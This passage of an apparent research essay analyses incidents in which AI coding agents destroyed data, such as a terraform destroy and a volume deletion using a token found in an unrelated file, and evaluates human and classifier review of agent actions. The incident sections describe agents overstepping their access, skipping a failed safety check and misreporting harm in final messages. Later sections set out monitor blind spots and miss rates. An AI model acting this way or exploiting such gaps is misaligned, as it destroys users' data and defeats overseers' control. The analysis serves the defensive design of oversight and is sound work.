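4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent said it would run `terraform destroy`, because removing the duplicates with the program that had created them would be cleaner. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it go ahead.

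The command deleted the course platform, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon's staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

This case fits the conjecture closely. The command contains the word "destroy", but it names no target and deletes whatever the state file lists. Before step 4, it would presumably have removed only duplicates. Grigorev read the agent's proposal, recognised that it would delete things, and had a sensible reason to allow it. Replacing the state file was just as decisive and looked much more routine. A list of what the command was about to delete would have included the database. Grigorev now has Terraform produce such a plan, reads it himself, and runs the commands by hand.

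People who describe this incident differ on which step was decisive. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which is step 2. Grigorev mainly blames himself for letting the agent run Terraform at all. The introduction to Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, describes a chain of small, reasonable-sounding decisions. The only recorded objection came from the agent, which objected to the shared setup in step 1 but not when that setup made `terraform destroy` dangerous about an hour later.

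### A borrowed token at PocketOS

PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies, lost its live database on April 24, 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the next day, its founder, Crane, says the company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate testing environment, when it found that some login details did not match.

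The agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send Railway a request containing the instruction `volumeDelete` and the identification number of the volume, which held the live database.

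The deletion, the use of the found token and the creation of such a powerful token each pass the counterfactual test. Railway's account of the incident adds another candidate. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same request directly, the volume was deleted immediately. If Railway had applied the delay to both, PocketOS could have reversed the deletion that afternoon.

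The request is clearly a deletion, but the volume's ID is a string of letters and digits that doesn't show whether the volume belongs to testing or to the live service. So this case fits the conjecture too. But a reviewer who had followed the session could have refused the request without looking up the volume, because nobody had asked for a deletion and the agent had taken the token from an unrelated file. The step that looked ordinary was creating the token. Crane says nothing warned him how much access it gave, and a person adding a web address has little reason to think about databases.

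### "Cancel my job"

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from an internal log of incidents in which the company's agents misbehaved. In one, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the jobs on the system, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic objects that the user may have meant a different job, and that the one the agent picked could have belonged to somebody else.

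The step to examine is the choice of the closest name, since the delete command only carries it out. The user had asked for a cancellation, so the deletion itself would not surprise a reviewer. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would need to know who owned the job, which the system presumably records. This incident is therefore a clearer example of the conjecture than PocketOS, where the lack of a request was itself a warning sign.

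However, Anthropic doesn't report whether the job was the wrong one or whether anyone lost work, so the example may not contain a decisive step. The closest name is probably the right one most of the time, so a reviewer who always asked the user to confirm it would interrupt many harmless cancellations.

In a similar example from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

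### How far the conjecture holds

The conjecture fails in other incidents. In one that a user reported on GitHub, an agent was reorganising files that Apple's iCloud had moved online and replaced with empty placeholders on the computer. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. Another agent, meant to send a small sum in cryptocurrency, got the units wrong and sent tokens that Wang, Alam and colleagues value at $441,000. In an example from Anthropic's log, an agent's attempt to install new software failed a safety check, so the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that set up a database costing $375 a month for a small development project.

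| Case | Final action | Looks destructive? | What made it wrong | Where a reviewer could have seen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A database push | Not clearly | The freeze and the shared database | Lemkin's instructions; project settings |
| DataTalks.Club | `terraform destroy` | Yes | The state file listed the live platform | A list of what the command would delete |
| PocketOS | `volumeDelete` and an identification number | Yes | Live data, and no request to delete | Railway's records; the conversation |
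| "Cancel my job" | Deleting a job | Yes | Possibly someone else's job | Ownership records |
| iCloud files | Deleting the originals | Yes | The copies were empty | The contents of the copies |
| Cryptocurrency | A transfer | No | The amount | The command, for someone who knew the unit |
| Skipped check | Installing software | No, but the option is a warning | The check had failed | The command and the previous result |
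| Costly database | Creating a database | No | The price | A price list and the size of the data |

The evidence supports the second half of the conjecture better than the first. In every row, what made the action wrong was at least partly outside the command, although the cryptocurrency transfer and the skipped check are near exceptions. The first half has weaker support because only four of the eight final actions clearly look destructive. The eight are not a random sample, but the catalogues also suggest that the first half is too strong. The agent destroyed data in 32 of the 72 incidents in the wild, and some of those losses came from commands that look harmless, such as a database push. Al Hasan and Biswas found destructive operations in about a quarter of the issues they studied.

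ROGUE-AI lists a wrong target, unchecked authority or disregard of an instruction as the root cause of 51 of its 72 incidents. All three causes concern a target or permission, which suggests that the command itself looked ordinary. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the labellers had no category for a command that was plainly wrong in itself.

The replications are a better test. Wang, Alam and colleagues built 108 of them, nearly all in two versions meant to differ only in the hazard that the original report had blamed, such as a shared database. Across five models, agents did harm in 18 to 33 percent of runs with the hazard and at most 1 percent of runs without it. In the Replit replication, the test command is the same in both versions, so a reviewer who saw only that command could not tell which version contained the hazard.

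Seeing what the agent saw would often not have been enough for a reviewer to spot the hazard either. The researchers had a language model review 164 harmful runs by two of the models. In 64 of them, the agent had read something that showed the hazard before it took the harmful step. In the other 100 it had not, so a reviewer would have needed to look beyond what the agent had read. The agents never named the hazard before acting, even in those 64 runs. In 15 of the 64, they quoted the evidence but did not treat it as a risk.

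The conversation usually shows whether the user consented to an action, so a reviewer can often judge consent before knowing anything about the target. This would have been enough at Replit and PocketOS. Identifying the target requires checking something outside the conversation, such as a state file or a list of who owns which job. At DataTalks.Club, the conversation would have misled a reviewer, because Grigorev had asked for a deletion and then watched the agent begin one.

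Consent can be hard to judge even when the whole conversation is available. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automatic reviewer had allowed and found that, in most cases, the reviewer had identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission.

### Quiet errors and unreliable witnesses

The developer with the costly database discovered the error six months later, from a bill of $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30. People notice a missing live database much sooner. This difference alone would make deletions overrepresented in public records, and journalists add to the imbalance by preferring dramatic stories. Among the 547 GitHub issues, Al Hasan and Biswas found 134 with destructive operations and only 2 in which an agent had bought too much computing capacity. Agents may delete things more often than they overspend, but these counts don't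 show that they do so 67 times as often. Errors that are hard to notice also tend to begin with commands that create or edit something, so the records probably make agents' decisive steps look more destructive than they are.

The people describing these incidents also have a stake in them. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) relies on Lemkin's account, although Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. In the PocketOS case, the customer and the vendor disagree about the earlier steps. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to one purpose. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower tokens, but that its process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane also wrote, before Railway recovered the data, that the backups had been deleted with the volume. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*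 (Mallett, 2026) puts the recovery two days after the deletion. All three companies got their data back, although in each case someone had first feared or announced that it was permanently lost.

Lemkin and Crane each published their agent's explanation, and journalists quoted both widely. The agent at PocketOS wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and listed the rules it had broken. This apparent confession is poor evidence of what led to the command, because the agent wrote it after Crane had asked why it had deleted the data, and so already had the outcome to explain. In the replications, Wang, Alam and colleagues compared agents' final messages with what had happened. One model's messages left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and another's did so in 18 of 49.

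METR, an organisation that tests AI models, looked for agents that knowingly went against their users' intentions, so its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has a different bias. It lists 44 incidents, 18 from METR's own tests and most of the rest from AI companies' publications. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its log, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 44. But METR mostly depends on companies to report incidents, and it says it cannot rule out much more severe ones that they kept to themselves or never noticed.

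## How well action-by-action review of AI agents performs

Until recently, users reviewed the individual actions of most coding agents. Before running a command that might do damage, the agent showed it to the user and waited for a yes or no. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began handing many of these decisions to a second model, and both published figures on how well it did.

### People approving commands

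Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of human approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

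Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. Anthropic's classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to fill in the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
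| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed. So the testers helped least with the commands the classifier missed, perhaps because some commands looked less alarming to both.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. The drop among testers fits the research on rare targets, since the earlier prompts had presumably given them little reason to refuse. But Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more people who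 click quickly.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6 percent figure to all human review. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making that product the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer with a live database at stake might read each command more carefully.

The dangerous command was also conspicuous, so the study measures attention rather than how well people recognise a dangerous step that looks ordinary. The 910 approvals still confirm that a recorded approval is weak evidence that a step looked ordinary. A less conspicuous command would presumably have got past more testers, and past the classifier more often.

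The study doesn't report a false-alarm rate for the testers. In everyday use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. That may be right, but careful reviewers would also have a high approval rate if nearly all the requested actions were harmless.

Many actions run without a person reviewing them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that let broad classes of command run without approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, some of them among the 80, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information. For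 example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. These 31 reports are closer to the problem of ordinary-looking steps than the planted commands were.

People may also overlook harmful actions when the result works. In the small preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants often decided whether to check an agent's work further by whether the result visibly functioned. That test could miss an agent that deleted someone else's files while building a working website.

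### What Anthropic's classifier receives

In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, the classifier does not check file reads, searches, or edits inside the project folder, the last because the user can review them through version control. It checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, unless a narrow rule written by the user already allows them.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot argue for its own action, and removes the results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. Including both also made the classifier worse at catching *overeager* actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest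 dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

A classifier can detect a mismatch between a request and an action from messages and commands alone. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked it.

Action-by-action reviews are much less help when the danger lies in an action's target. Some agents in the ROGUE-AI replications had read something that revealed the hazard, but the March classifier does not receive the results of commands, so it would not have received text that an agent read from a file. At DataTalks.Club, it would have had no information showing that the state file listed the live course platform. Anthropic concedes that if an agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier cannot distinguish a job the agent looked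 up from one it invented.

The lack of context can cause false alarms as well as misses. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two agents that sent commands to delete tables from production databases. Both tables were temporary, and a developer had just made them and intended to rebuild them, so the deletions were authorised and did no harm. The controls did not distinguish scratch tables from critical ones. A reviewer who saw only the command would have to treat both kinds of table alike, and so would either block harmless deletions or allow harmful ones.

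By August, Anthropic was supplying some of this context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It added the context after the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with invented attacks, and the miss rate on such attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

### A fast check and a slow one

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no check without reasoning, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, a slower check reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions.

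| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the fast check would block about 850, and the slow check would then release all but 40 of those. But the slow check also releases some dangerous actions, so the two checks together miss about 9 in 52, compared with about 3 in 52 for the fast check alone.

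When dangerous actions are rare, most blocks are false alarms, even if the classifier wrongly blocks only 0.4 percent of harmless actions. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million actions, the classifier would block about 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 4,000 harmless ones, so only one block in 49 would be justified. Users can tolerate this because the agent receives the reason for each block and usually finds another way to do the task.

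The 17 percent miss rate is uncertain, since 9 misses in 52 actions are compatible with a true rate of about 9 to 30 percent. A bigger limitation is that people had recognised all 52 actions as problems. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, some of which might even be among the 10,000 that Anthropic counted as harmless. The miss rate for ordinary-looking steps is unknown, and probably higher than 17 percent.

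Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about whether the user had consented, not about whether the action was dangerous, so the actions had not looked ordinary to the classifier. In one example, a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the agent force-pushed, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In another, the classifier treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for a new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. A person reading the same messages might also disagree with some of the labels.

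In its August report, Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. These sessions are better evidence than the planted commands in that the users had real work at stake. But the users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have done so because they were working on riskier systems.

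*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do limited damage, and the reviewer considers only requests to act outside it. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7.

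The reviewer approved 99.1 percent of a sample of real requests that users had also approved. Some of the 0.9 percent it refused may have been dangers that users missed rather than false alarms, because users approve almost everything. The reviewer refused 90.3 percent of invented cases of overeager behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues used invented cases because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure a miss rate. The people or models who write these cases choose actions that look dangerous to them, so the invented cases too are likely to leave out the most ordinary-looking steps.

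### Looking for risky steps in a log

A reviewer who sees the complete log of a task has much more information than one who sees a single command. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models use complete logs. Its 596 logs average 24 steps each, and 430 of the logs are risky. None of the runs involves an attacker. In one, an agent looks up the addresses of three hotels, the last lookup fails, and the agent reports an address for that hotel anyway.

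The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of flagged steps that are really risky, with recall R, the share of risky steps that the model flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model can score 100 only by flagging every risky step and nothing else. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the strongest models in the test, with people who had trained on the same guidelines as the annotators. For the question about whole runs, the score averages the F1 for safe runs and the F1 for risky ones.

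| Question | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Is this run risky? | 80 | 91 |
| Which steps are risky? | 59 | 90 |
| Which steps, and which of 5 kinds of error? | 46 | 82 |
| Which steps, and which of 12 finer kinds? | 36 | 73 |

The model was fairly good at recognising a risky run but much worse at finding the steps that made it risky, even though the scoring accepted any answer within three steps of the right one. Much of the drop to 46 and 36 comes from having to name the kind of error. A reviewer doesn't need to do that before blocking an action, so 59 is the fairer figure for finding the step.

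The human scores suggest that someone who had the whole log and knew what to look for could recognise most of these steps. But the scores probably make the task look easier than it is in practice, because the researchers kept a log only if all three of its annotators accepted it, which removed the doubtful cases.

A reviewer who must judge an action before it runs cannot see what happens afterward. Wang, Hou and colleagues came closer to this situation by cutting off 400 risky logs just after the first risky action and mixing them with 400 partial logs from safe runs. Readers can calculate Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rates from the published scores.

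| | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | 12% | 24% |
| Logs cut off after the first risky action | 60% | 6% |

The model flagged fewer logs of both kinds when they were shortened, so part of the rise in misses comes from its flagging less often overall. It also became worse at telling the two kinds apart. A complete log can show what went wrong afterwards and often contains several risky steps, whereas the shortened log contains only one. Nobody reports how well people did on the shortened logs. The model dates from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

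*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no such gap between accuracy on whole runs and on single steps. The researchers trained a small model to check an agent's actions before execution and to audit finished logs. Its average accuracy was 83.0 percent on whole runs and 84.8 percent on single steps. GPT-5.4, a much larger general model, scored 83.0 and 81.3 percent.

The two studies set different tasks. StepGuard receives one proposed action, along with everything before it, and classifies that action as safe or unsafe, while the models tested on HINTBench had to find the risky steps among about 24. An action-level reviewer is also given the action to judge, so the StepGuard result is encouraging. But the 84.8 percent is an average of 95.7 percent on one collection of actions and 73.8 percent on another, so the result depends heavily on the choice of test.

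Average accuracy can also hide a rate of missed unsafe cases or false alarms high enough to make a reviewer useless. Zheng, Li and colleagues compared several other models designed or adapted for this job. One missed 1 percent of the unsafe cases but raised false alarms on 74 percent of the safe ones. A general model with no special training missed 78 percent of the unsafe cases and raised false alarms on 1 percent of the safe ones. StepGuard was better balanced, missing about 14 percent and raising false alarms on about 22 percent in one comparison.

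A developer could not work with an agent that had a fifth of its harmless actions blocked. But the safe cases in a benchmark are probably harder than everyday actions, so this rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.4 percent. In two simulated environments, StepGuard reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by only 2.8 percentage points on average. In a third, built around harmful requests, the completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 71 to 53 percent.

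### Finding the decisive step after a failure

Researchers have also tested whether a model can find the decisive step when it knows the run failed. They usually start with Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs published in 2025, each labelled with its earliest decisive step. The best method from Zhang and colleagues, who published the collection, picked the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of runs but the exact step in only 14.2 percent. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

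The labelling was hard for people too. Three experts spent 84 hours on it in total, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their first answers.

Newer methods do much better. *DeFA*, from October 2026, has a model record which earlier steps each step drew information from, then trace the failure back through those links. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, start from the final result and select the earlier steps that fed into it. The table compares each method with showing the same model the whole log and asking it for the decisive step.

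| Collection | Failed runs | Asking directly | Best new result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | 17.9% | 52.7% (*DeFA*) |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | 300 | 69.7% | 80.3% (*DeFA*) |
| LongRCA | 1,140 | 1.1% | 23.6% (*CoLFA*) |

The collections differ more than the methods do. In Who&When Pro, researchers planted an error in each run, so they know where it is, and the scoring accepts several answers for some runs. The errors in Who&When arose naturally and often have more than one defensible label. LongRCA's logs average 156 steps, compared with about 9 for most of the runs in Who&When. Luo and colleagues also gave the model the correct answer to each task in Who&When but not in LongRCA, which may explain some of the difference between those two collections.

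Near misses explain part of the low scores. *DeFA* reports that the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, when asked directly, named the exact step in 14.7 percent of the Who&When runs but came within three steps in 72.8 percent. The second figure is less impressive because most of the logs are short. In a log of nine steps, for example, an answer of step five is within three steps of seven of them.

The prompt also makes a surprising difference. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 found the exact step in 36 percent of the longer Who&When runs with simple prompting. In tests by Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found it in 3 percent of the longer runs when shown the whole log at once. The models differ, but the prompts probably explain more of the gap. Scores on this task are therefore a poor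 measure of how much information the log contains about the decisive step.

### Hard to trace or ordinary-looking?

The low scores might be evidence that decisive steps look ordinary. If a model cannot find the step even when it knows the run failed, a reviewer who saw the step before the failure would seem to have had little chance of spotting it.

An example from *DeFA* suggests why that does not follow. A group of agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent fetched a table that put *Demon Slayer* tenth. Four steps later, another agent left that film out of its comparison, and the final count was five instead of six. A reviewer who saw only the comparison would have noticed nothing unusual, but one who checked it against the table could have caught the mistake. An investigator trying to identify the decisive step also has to establish that the table was right,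 that nobody corrected the error later, and that no earlier mistake would have spoiled the answer anyway. A reviewer deciding only whether to allow the comparison does not have to establish any of this.

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* that the consequences of an error often look worse than the error. In one run, an agent clicked the wrong link and spent many later steps trying to recover from the irrelevant page. A model that rates each step separately will tend to pick one of the failed recoveries instead of the click. This makes the decisive step hard for investigators to find afterwards, but the original reviewer would not have had this distraction, because the failed recoveries had not happened yet. The example also gives some support to the view that decisive steps look ordinary when taken, since a wrong click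 can look much like a right one.

A better test is to compare reviewers who have read the later steps with reviewers who have not. One of the original Who&When methods shows a model the log one step at a time, asks whether the current step is a mistake and stops at the first yes. If decisive steps looked ordinary when the agent took them and became obvious only later, this method should do much worse than showing the model the whole log. *DeFA* reports that it did better on Who&When, with 22 to 27 percent correct compared with 15 to 18 percent for the whole log. On the planted errors, the two methods were nearly level, at 66 to 72 percent step by step and 68 to 72 percent with the whole log.

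In about two thirds of the runs with planted errors, a model could pick out the decisive step without reading anything that came after it. This is perhaps the strongest evidence that many of these steps were recognisable at the time. But planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones. The test also included no successful runs, so we don't know how often a model that expects a mistake would flag a harmless step.

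There is also evidence that models' internal activity contains information about errors that is missing from their answers. Zheng, Wu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple statistical test applied to a model's internal activity, to pick out the failing step. On the shorter runs, a small open model called Qwen 7B named the right step at most 14 percent of the time, while a probe of the same model found it 48 percent of the time. These models process text from left to right, so the signal that the probe used must have been present by the time the step ended. But the probe was trained on runs with labelled errors, and it may have learned partly where in a log errors tend to fall, which would not help a reviewer judge an action on its merits.

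Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *CatchBench* that a low score can come from a log with too little information or from a weak method. To separate the two, they gave the same methods growing portions of the same logs and had them predict whether each run would fail. They measured the chance that a method ranks a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, where guessing gives 0.50. On a set of programming tasks, the best method scored 0.82 on average across the portions and 0.85 on finished logs. On a set of other tool-using tasks, the scores were 0.65 and 0.67. Reading to the end added little, although the average includes the finished logs, which narrows the gap. The lower scores on the second set could mean that its failures leave fewer signs, or that these methods are bad at reading them.

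Human reviewers seem to find it harder to trace an outcome to the step that decided it than to spot risky steps. Trained readers of the HINTBench logs found most of the risky steps, while the experts who labelled Who&When were often unsure which of several mistakes had decided the outcome. Low scores for finding the decisive step are therefore weak evidence that such steps look ordinary. The shortened HINTBench logs are more relevant because they ended at the first risky action, and the model missed 60 percent. Without human scores on the same shortened logs, it is unclear how many of those actions would have looked ordinary to a competent reviewer and how many the model failed to recognise.

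## What follows for the design of action-level review

Nobody has measured what share of AI agents' decisive steps look ordinary, but simple arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Let s be the share that look ordinary to someone who sees only the command. If a reviewer catches conspicuous decisive steps at rate c and ordinary-looking ones at rate o, the overall catch rate is

$$C=(1-s)\,c+s\,o$$

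Suppose a reviewer catches 90 percent of decisive steps that look conspicuous and 20 percent of those that look ordinary. The reviewer then catches 55 percent of all decisive steps if half of them look ordinary, and 34 percent if four fifths do. Both assumed rates are illustrative. The 90 percent is close to what Anthropic's classifier achieved on conspicuous planted commands. The 20 percent is a guess, which assumes the reviewer sees a little more than the command and so can do better than blocking at random.

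If 80 percent of decisive steps look ordinary (s = 0.8), catching every conspicuous step would raise a reviewer's overall catch rate only from 34 to 36 percent. Doubling the catch rate for ordinary-looking steps, from 20 to 40 percent, would raise the overall rate to 50 percent.

False alarms limit how strict the reviewer can be. If 10 of 100,000 actions are decisive, a reviewer with the same 0.4 percent false-alarm rate as Anthropic's classifier would stop about 400 harmless actions to catch between 3 and 6 decisive ones.

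*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that searches computer records for signs of an attacker. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even software that detected every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2 percent would be real. Axelsson took research on control rooms to suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

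Claude Code partly avoids this problem by sending each block back to the agent. It starts asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, about 5,000 harmless actions would produce twenty blocks.

### Stopping what cannot be undone

A reviewer who can't tell whether an action is a mistake can still ask whether anyone could reverse it. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people and agents work together, developers label each kind of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling down a page never does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask for approval.

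Labeling actions by how reversible they are is harder than it looks. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible". When Sufi re-rated 148 of them with an AI assistant's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the old ones, and 67 of the other 73 were more severe. The right label can also depend on circumstances. For example, reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

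An undo command can do damage. In one set of tests, an agent edited a file and somebody else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's change but also erased the other person's work. In another test, deleting a table that an agent had added to a database also deleted a row that somebody had since added to the table. The database then looked the same as it had before the agent acted, so a simple comparison would have shown a perfect recovery.

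Asking for confirmation before every irreversible action also leads people to approve out of habit. In the ledger case, the administrator would have had to confirm the deletion every morning, and after a thousand harmless deletions would surely have said yes. Making the deletion reversible would have been better, for example by moving old files to a holding folder for a month. Railway's 48-hour delay made deletions reversible for customers who used its website.

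*Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, applies the idea more widely. Before any destructive action, the system saves enough information to undo it. Saved information can't recall an email or a published message, so the design calls for a person to approve irreversible actions that affect outside systems.

Researchers can test a reviewer of irreversible actions without giving it the benefit of hindsight. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), an AI supervisor watches an agent in a simulated office without knowing whether the agent will succeed. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor can allow it or substitute another, but it can intervene only once per run. Needless interventions and missed mistakes both lower its score, so it can't do well by always intervening.

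### Showing the reviewer what a command does

Sometimes a reviewer can't tell from a command alone what it would do. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old build files and rebuild a program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. What this deletes depends on instructions in another file, which might remove only temporary files or might remove the source code and its whole history.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that tries out each command before a model decides whether to allow it. Caper saves a snapshot, runs the command in a sandbox without network access, and gives the model a short report of which files changed and what the command tried to contact. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

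The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The dangerous step was therefore designed to look ordinary to anyone who saw only the request and the command. The table shows how the results changed with the information the approving model received.

| What the model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
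|---|---|---|
| Command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Without a report of the command's observed effects, giving the model more of the conversation made it more suspicious of dangerous and safe commands alike. Having the model predict the effects reduced harm further but left false alarms unchanged. The model could tell dangerous commands from their safe counterparts only when it had the report. The conversation then added nothing useful, probably because no user in these tasks wanted the file deleted. In real work users often do, and a reviewer needs the conversation to know that.

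The trial run added about half a second to each allowed command and raised the cost of a task from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. But a trial run works only for effects that stay inside the sandbox. At DataTalks.Club, `terraform destroy` acted on Amazon's servers, so a trial run without network access would have shown little more than a failed connection. The reviewer needed the list of planned deletions that Terraform can produce. Wu and colleagues also warn that a malicious tool could detect the sandbox and run harmlessly in it, or spread the harm over several commands that each look harmless.

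A reviewer can sometimes save effort by looking up one important fact. Sending code to a private repository is routine, but sending the same code to a public one may be a leak, so Anthropic told its classifier whether the repository was public or private. On a set of attacks Anthropic had never seen, the classifier used this and other added context to catch about half of those it had previously missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. The designers had to know in advance which fact would matter, though. In the ledger case, it was the state of a backup disk, which few people would think to attach to a request to delete scratch files.

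### Reviewing the plan

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3 percent of individual permission prompts. This difference is weak evidence that plan review catches more decisive steps. People may read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, such as the choice of method or the amount of work, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous.

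Wang, Wen and colleagues found that plans often contain the wrong assumption behind a later failure, which is a better reason to review them. A reviewer who corrected the assumption in the plan would not have to recognise its consequences later.

People are not reliably good at correcting an AI's plan before it runs. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Some could edit the assistant's plan before the assistant carried it out. Editing improved one flawed plan slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, but made all three perfect plans worse. Many participants trusted the flawed plans because they seemed plausible.

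A good plan can also fail when the agent carries it out. In one task the plan was correct, but the assistant often chose a travel itinerary that didn't match the user's instructions. Among participants who could step in during execution, 22 to 23 percent got the right result, compared with 3 to 6 percent of those who couldn't. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command, as the survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out.

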